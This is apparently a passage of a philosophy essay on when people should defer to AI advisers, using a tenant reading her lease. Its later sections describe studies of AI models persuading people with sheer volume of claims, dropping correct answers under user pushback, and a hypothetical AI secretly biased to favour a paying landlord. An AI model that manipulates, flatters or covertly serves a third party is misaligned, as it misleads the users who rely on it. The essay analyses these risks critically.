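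Correspondence chess players have days to think about a move and may use engines, and they now seem to have little room to outplay each other. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and that he won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread on the US Chess forum, notes that in the 32nd championship nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. The humans may still have added something, because if perfect play leads to a draw, a person might improve many moves and still draw nearly every game.

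If the tenant is like these players, she should spend less time rereading the "additional occupants" clause and more time choosing an AI and making sure it has all her documents. But a chess engine has the complete position, while the AI has only the papers the tenant gives it.

### Accepting wrong advice

People also make the opposite error, called *automation bias*, when they accept an AI's wrong answer, even if their own was right. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions did so in 540 (36%) of the 1,494 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. They were also among the readiest to accept its right answers, at 77%. The radiologists reading knee scans accepted 9% of the AI's wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. Users who follow an AI more readily will usually accept more of both its right and wrong answers.

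That trade benefits a user who is far less accurate than the AI. In the running example, the tenant would lose 9 right answers and gain 172 by moving from the radiologists' habits to the endoscopists'. The trade is worse on the questions that are hardest for the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which the AI had low confidence, and 77% of them adopted its suggestion when it was right, while 61% did when it was wrong. Their agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the AI was right by only 1.26. The tenant's agreement multiplies those odds by 2.33 if she reads the lease before she sees the AI's answer.

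People who rejected a wrong suggestion didn't do much better. They were right only 29% of the time, because with more than two options they could replace one wrong answer with another.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could suspend judgment and some had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Those with access almost never said "I don't know". When no money was at stake, they were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for people without the AI, and they were more confident. Rewards for accuracy made them ask the AI less and suspend judgment somewhat more, but still far less than people without it.

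The low accuracy resulted from choosing a bad adviser, so it doesn't show what happens with a good one. But people also stopped saying "I don't know", and that might matter even with the tenant's AI. When she would lose 12 times as much by acting wrongly as she would gain by acting rightly, she does best to hold back whenever she and the AI disagree. She can't follow that policy if an answer on the screen makes her forget that she can hold back.

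A very accurate adviser can also make people careless. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, found that those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters drove the effect. He concludes that a person and an AI may perform best together when the AI is worse. This depends on how much the person can contribute. A tenant who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time will still be right 95% of the time, and a worse AI would help her only if her closer attention more than made up for its additional mistakes.

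Automation bias doesn't seem to be a serious problem among judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In one study they review, the influence of the recommendations fell over time.

### From behavior to rational belief

These experiments mostly record decisions, while preemptionists and total-evidence theorists disagree mainly about what credences people should have and what those credences should be based on. But the clinical data include the clinicians' first answers, so they can be used to check whether those answers added any information about the correct answer once the AI's answer was known.

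| Data set | AI right overall | AI right when the clinician agreed at first | AI right when the clinician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| Knee MRI | 80% | 92% | 56% |

For the ECGs, the AI's verdict almost completely screened off the clinician's own opinion. A preemptionist who kept her confidence in the AI's verdict at 0.70, whatever she had thought herself, would have been almost exactly right. For the knee scans, a radiologist's first opinion was substantial evidence about whether the AI was right, so staying at 0.80 would have been far too low when she had agreed with the AI and far too high when she had disagreed. In both cases the AI was still more likely to be right than the clinician when they disagreed, so total-evidence theorists would also tell clinicians to adopt its verdict unless they had some further sign that it was wrong.

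However, both AIs were simulated. Their mistakes came from the design of the experiment, so the clinicians' mistakes might overlap differently with a real system's. The two real AIs were both less accurate than the clinicians who used them. None of the seven therefore shows how many mistakes clinicians share with a real AI that is more accurate than they are, and we would need to know that to choose between the two views.

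Decisions can also be a poor guide to beliefs. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with judges following the recommendations because doing so reduces their liability for mistakes. A judge with this motive may follow the tool without trusting it. Conversely, a participant who won't call a stranger a liar may privately think that the AI is right.

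When people override the system because they think it is wrong, a total-evidence theorist can say that they weighed their own opinions badly. A preemptionist can reply that deferring to the system is a rule people can follow, which is better than a weighing they get wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives this reply some support, since its experimental conditions changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they judged its advice.

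That is an argument for deferring as a policy for people who are typical of those in the studies. But a rule against overrides would have worsened the decisions of about six of the 62 bail judges. Still, a judge who hasn't seen the results of her own overrides should expect to be among the other 56.

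## How can a weaker reasoner tell when not to defer?

The tenant's calculations all assume that the AI is right 95% of the time, but real users rarely get to see such a figure. An actual tenant has only a confidently worded paragraph about subletting. If she can't tell whether the paragraph is right, how can she tell whether its source is reliable? And what should she do when an answer seems plainly false to her?

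In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds this too pessimistic, because someone who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

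Goldman imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. She has no opinion of her own that she would rely on, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is much less useful when the adviser is an AI.

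### Judging the arguments

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't assess whether they are true. But she can observe how two experts debate. If one offers a rebuttal to every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the rebuttals succeed. Quick and smooth replies may also be a sign, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much.

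An AI system can produce a smooth reply to almost any objection, so the tenant can learn very little from the smoothness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such replies are. People rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

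The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount they wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims they heard barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

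So a novice who takes a detailed argument as a sign of expertise may just be responding to its length. But the AI systems in this experiment had instructions to persuade people of political stances, so the result doesn't show how often people come to believe falsehoods after asking an AI a neutral question. Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

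Checking the individual claims would not fully protect the tenant either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed a test of accuracy, and the researchers conclude that inaccurate claims were not the main cause of its effect. This is unsurprising, since a landlord's lawyer could argue against subletting without saying anything false. Disclosure helped, because the chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was meant to persuade them.

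Many AI systems display the steps of their reasoning, but these may not give Goldman's novice the evidence they need. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which the displayed steps did not match the process that produced the answer. Users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for reasons.

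The steps the AI displays are poor evidence of how it reached its answer, and so of its expertise, but they may still contain good evidence about the lease. If they quote a clause, the tenant can check the lease for it, however the AI produced the quotation.

### Agreement and credentials

Asking several other advisers and going with the majority may not help the tenant. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand such followers add no support to the guru's opinion, however reliable he is. The same is true of a follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru but is as likely to share his mistakes as his correct opinions.

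John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume experts' opinions are independent until we have evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that two people in the same field very often learn from the same third party. His reply applies even more strongly to AI systems, which have learned from many of the same texts. Suppose the tenant consults two AIs that are each right on 950 leases in 1,000, and the second makes 40 of the first's 50 mistakes. They agree on 940 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Their agreement raises her credence from 0.95 to only 0.96, whereas it would reach 0.997 if their mistakes were independent.

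Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that following the majority is often a bad idea but denies Goldman's general principle about opinions that aren't independent. For example, if a thousand solicitors each tried several AI systems on cases they later saw decided, and all chose the same one, their choice would be evidence of its quality even though they now only repeat its answers. People who chose it because it came with their phones would give the tenant no such evidence.

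Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement. A university that awards a degree confirms that the holder has mastered the profession's basic methods and accepted what it considers the basic facts, so credentials are only as good as the profession. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their qualifications.

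An AI's credentials are mostly its test scores, and a test score may show less about an AI than it would about a person. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly also notice that page four of a lease is missing, so nobody tests for it. An AI might pass the exam but be unable to notice the missing page. Lack and colleagues use the term "fallacy of composition" for users' generalising from narrow performance to broad competence. They also describe a systematic review of studies that claimed to show AI surpassing clinicians, in which only a tiny fraction of the studies were designed in a way that could support the claim. That review covered an earlier generation of medical AI, but it is still a good reason to ask how a test was run before relying on its result.

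### Interests and biases

If one expert has a reason to mislead and the other doesn't, the novice should trust the other. Goldman notes that information about experts' interests is often comparatively easy to get. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

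Reports sponsored by a company can still be informative despite figures like these. A favorable report from the company is weak evidence, because it would probably have been favorable anyway, but an unfavorable one is strong evidence. Similarly, if a landlords' association supplied the tenant's AI, a "yes, you may sublet" would be stronger evidence than a "no".

The tenant can ask who pays a human expert. With an AI, she may have at least two parties to ask about, the company that trained it and the business that offers it to her, which may have given it instructions she can't see. Hackenburg and colleagues worry particularly about the AI companies, which can decide which positions their models will argue for. Goldman says a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect because other experts will confirm it. If the leading AI systems all favored landlords, the tenant couldn't discover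 this by comparing them.

### Extending a track record

Goldman thinks that an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. But if she can't judge the expert's answers, how can she know that the earlier ones were right?

His solution is that a question can be esoteric at one time and *exoteric*, or open to anyone, at another. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that this person has a special ability, without understanding how it works. AI systems can build a track record in the same way, for example with forecasts, computer programs that anyone can test by running them, and diagnoses that a later operation confirms.

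But people mostly want advice on questions whose answers they cannot check before they have to act, and some of those answers can never be checked. To rely on the AI's track record for these questions, the tenant has to assume that the AI is about as good at them as at the questions somebody has checked. With an astronomer, this assumption is often reasonable, because the theory that predicts eclipses also gives the moon's position when nobody was looking. With an AI it is riskier. Developers can most easily train and test a system on questions with known answers, so it may be best at those.

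The AI's 95% record could mislead the tenant in either direction. Suppose the AI earned it on leases that had gone to court. People tend to go to court over unclear leases, so the AI may do better on an ordinary one. But it may have learned from published reports of those rulings, in which case its record is evidence of memory rather than of an ability to read leases. Lange's condition that a question must lie within the AI's validated domain assumes that somebody has already checked for both possibilities.

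One remedy is to pay to have some of the unchecked questions checked. A tenants' union could pick leases at random from those that never reached a court and pay a good lawyer to examine them. It would need a fair number, because an AI that is right 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 leases in a row right. Even 59 straight successes would only just begin to show that the AI is right more often than that.

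Unlike Goldman's novice, the tenant has an opinion of her own that is better than chance. Philip Kitcher, whom Goldman discusses, uses the term *direct calibration* for when scientists judge their colleagues by how often those colleagues agree with them. The tenant can judge the AI in the same way, just as she could notice a faulty update by disagreeing with the AI more often. But this measure is crude. After 100 leases, her estimate of the AI's success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and it will be too high if she and the AI share many mistakes.

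Few users collect any evidence. Lack and colleagues point out that people soon stop trusting a coffee machine that works only half the time, because they notice when there is no coffee. But they also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written summaries click through to the source. Someone who never checks the sources can use a system for years without learning how often it is right.

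### Answers that look absurd

Sometimes the answer itself seems to show that the adviser is mistaken. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) imagines that her pastor, whom she takes to be an authority on morals, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. On the preemption view, his word replaces all her evidence about men and women, so she would be fully rational to believe him. Lackey thinks any view with this result must be wrong.

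Zagzebski answers that you can stop treating a person as an authority. If a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you may conclude that she isn't an authority after all. Grundmann, himself a preemptionist, thinks this reply fails. You would be using your own views about medicine to reject the doctor, and those no longer have any weight on the preemption view. Similarly, Fred couldn't rebut the news about the red light by pointing out how red his widgets looked.

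Grundmann instead lets laypeople use reasons from *outside* the expert's domain, because preemption doesn't touch those. He describes three main kinds:

- Other people's opinions. If 4,000 pills an hour were ever a normal prescription, the patient would have heard of it, so her doctor probably disagrees with most other doctors.
- Logic and the meanings of words. When five friends split a bill of 242 euros and one of them works out that each owes 450, nobody needs to redo the division to see that a share can't exceed the total.
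- Other fields. A forecast that it will rain potatoes conflicts with physics, since potatoes grow underground, where the wind can't easily pick them up.

Grundmann goes through eight outrageous judgments and finds that such reasons allow a layperson to reject six. The exceptions are the cases of the pills and the pastor, because people in an isolated community might not know what other doctors or moral authorities think. He accepts that people there could rationally believe the pastor, and adds that rational beliefs are sometimes false.

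Jäger replies that reasons of these kinds may be missing where people need them most. In a thoroughly corrupt society, a bad authority may make no logical mistakes, contradict no other field and face no dissenting colleagues. Jäger instead answers Lackey by arguing that a bigoted pastor was never a genuine authority, because he is not in a better position to know the truth. But Jäger admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authorities and can't tell.

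Grundmann's layperson can use physics to criticize a weather forecaster because physics and forecasting are different fields. But if a tenant asks an AI about her lease, and the AI is better than she is at law, logic, arithmetic and physics, she has almost no field left from which to criticize it. Grundmann considers a forecaster who also knows more physics than the layperson, and replies that the layperson can still go by what physicists say. The tenant could likewise go by what other people say about leases, as long as they haven't asked the same AI.

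It is also unclear where a domain ends. When the AI claims that the tenant owes her landlord her car, she may use the fact that she has never heard of a tenant losing a car this way, because that is evidence about other people, but not her belief that leases don't cover cars, because that is about leases. Yet she probably believes that leases don't cover cars because she has never heard of such a case. A total-evidence theorist doesn't need to separate the two.

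### When a sense of falsehood should win

Grundmann's other point is that true answers can look absurd too. If a rope tied tightly around the earth's equator were made 12 meters longer and held at the same height all the way round, most people think the gap between the rope and the ground would be almost nothing. It would be about 1.9 meters. A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so adding 12 meters to the circumference adds 12/2π meters to the radius, whatever the circle's size.

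An answer can seem absurd and still be true, but a user's sense that it is false is evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often her sense is wrong on that kind of question. Suppose an AI is right 99.9% of the time on questions with two equally likely options. Before the user thinks about its answer, the odds that it is right are 999 to 1. The table uses Bayes' theorem to update those odds when the answer strikes her as false.

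| Question | Chance that a true answer seems false to her | Chance that a false answer seems false to her | Odds once the answer seems false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple sum | 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost 1 | About 1,000 to 1 that the AI is wrong |
| A familiar fact | 1 in 500 | 499 in 500 | 2 to 1 that the AI is right |
| A lease | 30% | 70% | About 430 to 1 that the AI is right |
| The Monty Hall puzzle | 85% | At most 100% | At least 850 to 1 that the AI is right |

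With a simple sum, she should reject the answer even though the AI is extremely reliable, because she is even more reliable on that kind of question. With a lease, she should accept it. The Monty Hall puzzle is another of Grundmann's examples. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door, which he knows has no car behind it, and offers to let her switch. Switching doubles her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in experiments about 85% of people don't switch. The table is based on the assumption that the right answer would also seem false to about 85% of people. Since nearly everyone has that reaction to the right answer, the reaction is almost no evidence that the answer is false.

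Preemptionists can accept three of these rows. Grundmann suggests that a calculator may be an expert only on complicated problems, in which case the user isn't a layperson about simple sums and doesn't have to defer. For the lease and the puzzle, both sides recommend the AI's answer with almost the same confidence. They disagree about the familiar fact. The user is less reliable than the AI, erring once in 500 times to its once in 1,000. If the AI counts as an authority, a preemptionist would have her stay 99.9% confident in its answer even when her memory contradicts it. The correct figure is 67%, so if the AI had told her to mix two cleaning products that she remembers are dangerous together, she should look it up first.

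She can't tell which row she is in from how certain she feels, because the wrong answer to the Monty Hall puzzle can feel as certain as a simple sum. Grundmann cites research by Dunning and Kruger suggesting that people who are bad at a task are also bad at noticing that they are, and so tend to find opposing views outrageous. She is safer going by how well people like her generally do on that kind of question. Hardly anyone gets 2 + 2 wrong, but even an error rate of one in a million would have to include the times she misreads the screen.

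### Reliability without honesty

An adviser can know the right answer and give a different one. Hexsel discusses Lackey's argument from the case of an American gynecologist who used his medical standing to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects to what such a doctor is doing and he tells her that it is standard practice. That is a question about gynecology, on which he is an authority. Lackey argues that, on the preemption view, his word screens off all her reasons for thinking otherwise, so she ought to believe that she isn't being assaulted.

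Hexsel replies that the layperson should defer to what an authority *believes*, and this doctor doesn't believe what he says. If he has already begun to assault her when he gives the assurance, she has plenty of reason to doubt his sincerity, so the question of preemption never arises.

On this reply, her protection depends on noticing the abuse before he reassures her. If he reassures her first, a preemptionist can still say that what she then sees and feels is new evidence, which he couldn't have taken into account. But her reasons for thinking that he is lying are largely the same as her reasons for thinking that the procedure isn't standard. If she had to set them aside on the medical question, it would be strange for them to count fully when she judges his honesty. On the total-evidence view, she can use them for both questions, whatever the order of events.

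The tenant needs to know whether the AI's mistakes are scattered or occur where somebody gains from them, and this doesn't require settling whether a machine can lie. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 leases belong to one large landlord who has paid to influence the AI. It answers "no subletting" on all 100, although half of them allow it, and answers the other 900 correctly. Its overall success rate is 95%, but its "no" is not evidence on that landlord's leases. A tenant who reads one of them as allowing sublets should therefore be 70% confident that she is right. If she knows only the overall rate and weighs her reading in the usual way, she will be 89% confident that she is wrong.

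A success rate therefore can't show that an adviser is honest. To detect this bias, someone would have to sort the AI's answers by who benefits, which a single tenant can't do with only her own lease.

### Answers that give way

The opposite fault is telling users what they want to hear. The tenant can easily test for it by saying she thinks the answer is wrong. If the AI apologizes and changes its answer, should she conclude that she was right?

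Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what happens when users object in this way. They asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged the answers with stock phrases like "That's completely false", whether or not the answer was false. Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in about 1.5%. The share of replies that dropped the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model, and the differences did not track the models' capability.

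About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct. Suppose the models dropped 15% of their factual answers too under this kind of pressure. Out of 1,000 answers, 960 would be right and 40 wrong, and the models would drop 150. Even if those 150 included all 40 wrong answers, the other 110 would be right, so at least 73% of the dropped answers would have been correct.

The tenant can do the same calculation for her lease. When she and the AI disagree, the odds are 8.1 to 1 that the AI is right. Suppose it withdraws 15% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones when she objects without giving a reason. If it withdraws its answer, the odds fall by half to about 4 to 1, so she should still be 80% confident in the withdrawn answer. Her own reading would become more likely than the AI's only if the AI withdrew wrong answers more than eight times as often as right ones.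 If the AI keeps its answer, her confidence in it should rise only from 89% to 91%.

A human expert who backs down without hearing a new argument may never have been sure, but a model may do so because of how its developers trained it. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work that traces this habit partly to training on human preferences, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. They also mention an experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

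The tone of the reply is an even worse guide than its content. The models validated the user in some way in 85% of their replies and apologized outright in 33%. But 59% of the replies with an apology kept the original claim, so a user who reads "you're absolutely right, I apologize" as a correction may not notice that the answer hasn't changed.

If the AI responds to a challenge by sending the tenant to a lawyer, that may be good advice, but it isn't a sign that the first answer was wrong. The models referred users to an outside authority in 49% of their replies about legal advice and 57% of those about health, but in only about 14% of those about political or religious advice. Alnasser and colleagues think the difference depends more on whether there is an obvious profession to recommend than on how much is at stake.

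The tenant can test how easily her AI's answer shifts toward her opinion by starting two new conversations about the same lease. In one she insists that she may sublet, and in the other that she may not. If the AI ends up agreeing with her both times, she should ignore its agreement and go back to the answer it gave before she stated her opinion. She doesn't have this reason to go back if the answer changed because she gave the AI new evidence, such as her landlord's letter.

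## What is lost when a user stops reasoning for themselves?

Even if the tenant's AI passes all these tests and is right 95% of the time, several philosophers think she loses something by adopting its answer without thinking about her lease. She may fail to understand the lease, become closed-minded, lose her skill at reading leases, or deprive other people of an independent opinion.

Whether these losses count against preemption depends on what causes them. Preemption lets the tenant read her lease and work out what it says, as long as she doesn't let her reading affect her belief. Similarly, a student who does an old exam paper and then marks it from the answer key does all the reasoning, but believes the key wherever it differs from her answers. A preemptionist can therefore avoid any loss that comes only from not reading the lease.

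### Understanding

Suppose a mathematician has settled Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. You can learn whether it is true either by having her tell you or by taking a harmless serum that lets you follow the proof. Hazlett, in *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, thinks many people would choose the serum. Many would also ask to see the proof after learning the answer, so they must want something besides a true belief.

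Users may want understanding, which Jäger describes as grasping the connections among the parts of a complex whole. Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin in holding that understanding can be broader, deeper or more significant. A tenant's understanding of her lease is broader if she can relate the ban on subletting to the rest of the lease, deeper if she sees more of the connections between the clauses, and more significant if she knows which clauses matter most. With this understanding, she could work out what would change if the landlord deleted the ban, whereas if she only had an AI's answer that she can't sublet, she would have to ask again.

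In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority helps people weigh their own reasons properly among all the reasons for and against a claim. She may not know the answer herself, as Plato's Socrates often didn't. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see where they went wrong and where they were right, rather than swap their reasons for the teacher's opinion.

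Croce illustrates the objection with someone who thinks tuna tartare needs half an hour in the oven. A chef tells him not to cook the tuna. If he merely adopts her belief, he still doesn't know how to make the dish. But this shows only that he should also ask her for the recipe. He can still believe her at once and give his old view no weight. Hazlett makes a similar point against Alison Hills, who thinks that trusting testimony on moral questions is in tension with relying on one's own understanding. Someone who believes on another person's word that eating meat is wrong can still wonder why.

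In her 2016 reply to Jäger, as Croce reports it, Zagzebski describes a birdwatcher who thinks he sees a red cardinal and asks an ornithologist, who agrees. Zagzebski says he can see nothing about the bird that the ornithologist hasn't already noticed, so adding his reasons to the ornithologist's wouldn't justify his belief any better. She may be right, but this doesn't answer the Socratic objection, which is about understanding rather than justification.

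She has a better answer in her view that nobody can pass on understanding by testimony. If so, the AI's "no" can't replace the tenant's understanding of her lease, because it isn't the same kind of thing. Preemption would then apply only to the tenant's beliefs, and Jäger could show at most that preemption leaves out something valuable.

Croce thinks preemption can apply to understanding too. His example is again the grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe. The child believes that fish come up for air once a night, when nobody can see them, and she persuades him of a better explanation. But if the explanation convinces him because it fits other things he knows, he has learned from her without deferring to her. If he accepts it only because she gave it, he has a new belief about fish but may not understand them any better.

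So the tenant can avoid most of this loss by reading the lease and asking the AI to explain its answer, whichever view she holds. Believing the AI may even help, because thinking she has made a mistake gives her a reason to look for it. She will have made one in the 285 disagreements where the AI is right. But in the other 35 her reading was correct, and she may reject good reasoning and then misread her next lease. A total-evidence theorist faces nearly the same danger, since she should also be 89% confident that she is mistaken when the AI disagrees with her.

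### Intellectual virtue

In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, Wright argues that preemption makes us closed-minded toward ourselves. Jäger sets out her other argument, which concerns the authority's character. If an authority's belief replaces other people's reasons, it seems it should replace them for the authority too. The authority would then have a reason to keep her belief whatever anyone else said. Wright thinks this attitude is always a vice, because it makes the authority unresponsive to many good reasons and discourages curiosity and openness.

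Jäger offers two replies on Zagzebski's behalf. An authority might not think of herself as one, and then she has no such reason to ignore others. Also, preemption would at most let her disregard the reasons of people who know less than she does, so she could still learn from people who know as much as she does or more.

People who know less can also be worth listening to. Jäger thinks that in philosophy, politics and religion, a naive question can help an authority notice something she has overlooked, though he grants that a cosmologist can ignore laypeople's fantasies about life in outer space.

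The running example supports this repaired version of Wright's argument. If the AI's developers checked only the 320 answers out of 1,000 that the tenant disputes, they would find 35 of the AI's 50 mistakes, so they would be foolish to ignore her objections. But if her reading is evidence for the developers, it must be worth something to her too, so this is the earlier question of whether the AI's answer screens off her reading.

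Separating reasoning from belief doesn't answer Wright's charge that preemption closes our minds to ourselves. A tenant who does the reasoning but still believes the AI would be diligent, and perhaps curious, but she wouldn't be open to her own reasons on this question. Similarly, a manager who asks for objections after signing a contract isn't open-minded about it, however carefully he listens.

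Still, disregarding one's own impressions isn't always a vice. Fred isn't closed-minded when he ignores how red his widgets look under the red light. The tenant's reading, unlike his impressions, carries some information. But if she ignores it, her credence is less accurate than it could be, and we don't need a theory of virtue to explain why that is a mistake. The argument from virtue adds something only if the habit spreads, for example if she comes to distrust her own reading when she has no reliable adviser to ask.

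### Skill

Lange worries about "expertise atrophy", in which experts who always defer to an AI lose the ability to check it. He thinks his total-evidence account reduces this risk, because experts who combine their own reasoning with the AI's output have to stay active. He doesn't measure this effect, but researchers have since looked for loss of skill among endoscopists, whose AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies.

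Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). In colonoscopies without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the endoscopists began using AI to 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a small or a large decline.

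The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. For example, if endoscopists tended to use the AI on patients they expected to have polyps, they would find fewer polyps in the remaining patients even with unchanged skill. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that may not capture everything an endoscopist knows about a patient. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

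A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted an endoscopist as experienced after 1,000 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp 5 millimeters or larger.

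| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the statistical model allows for differences between endoscopists, the inexperienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp are almost the same before and after (an odds ratio of 1.03). They seem to have kept some of their gain partly because the three with the lowest rates at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced endoscopists were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

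For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial therefore can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found, although the two studies counted different things.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they tested endoscopists after removing the AI, whereas Budzyń and colleagues tested endoscopists who were still using it for other patients. If so, any loss of skill might be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian endoscopists may have paid little attention to the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. In that case, they were unlikely to lose skill by relying on it.

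These studies bear on Lange's claim, though they don't compare preemption with the total-evidence view. The AI only marks suspicious spots, and the endoscopist decides what to do about them. So if Budzyń and colleagues did detect a loss of skill, it happened to people who still had to use their own judgment. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's eyes travel less across the screen when they use such a system, so they may get worse at searching because they do less of it.

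If that is right, practice protects a skill, and giving weight to one's own judgment helps only if it leads to practice. A tenant who reads every lease before she asks the AI, and then believes the AI, gets as much practice as one who follows the total-evidence view and weighs her own reading alongside the AI's answer. She can also check her reading against the AI's answer, which is right 95% of the time.

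Lange could reply that a user will soon stop reading if what she reads can never change her belief. But a total-evidence theorist can give her a better reason to read only when she can withhold judgment, because otherwise reading never changes her verdict.

Suppose she stops reasoning for herself and her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. When she disagrees with the AI, her credence in its answer should then be about 0.927 instead of 0.89. If acting on a wrong answer does 12 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, she needs a credence of at least 0.923 to act. She should now act on the AI's answer even when she disagrees, so her own reading no longer affects what she should do at these stakes. She has also become worse at noticing when the AI deteriorates. If an update cut the AI's accuracy to 60%, her rate of disagreement with it would rise by only 7 percentage points instead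 of 14.

Such losses matter only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Sánchez reports a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If endoscopists gained 14.4 percentage points with the AI and lost 6 without it, their overall detection rate would rise as long as they used it in at least 30% of colonoscopies. This calculation combines two studies with very different starting rates, so it only illustrates how one might weigh the loss against the benefit. Patients in a clinic without the AI would still be worse off.

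### Independent judgment as a public good

Philosophers disagree about whether thinking for oneself is a virtue. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), Levy holds that social animals need social virtues instead. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025), Simpson and Handfield reply to another of Levy's works, arguing that it is still irrational to defer uncritically to authority. Hazlett takes a position between them in *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief* (2016). He defends the preference for thinking for oneself against the charge that it is selfish, and holds that it is a social virtue, meaning a character trait that tends to benefit the society of the person who has it.

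In Hazlett's main example, a villain will free a group of hostages only if they give the right answer to a hard arithmetic problem. The hostages are all decent at arithmetic and about equally good. They are more likely to get it right if each works alone and they then compare answers than if they adopt the answer of one person picked at random. One hostage, Elinor, agrees to work alone but instead copies her neighbor's answer and watches lectures on her iPad. The group now has one fewer independent answer, so it is more likely to get the problem wrong.

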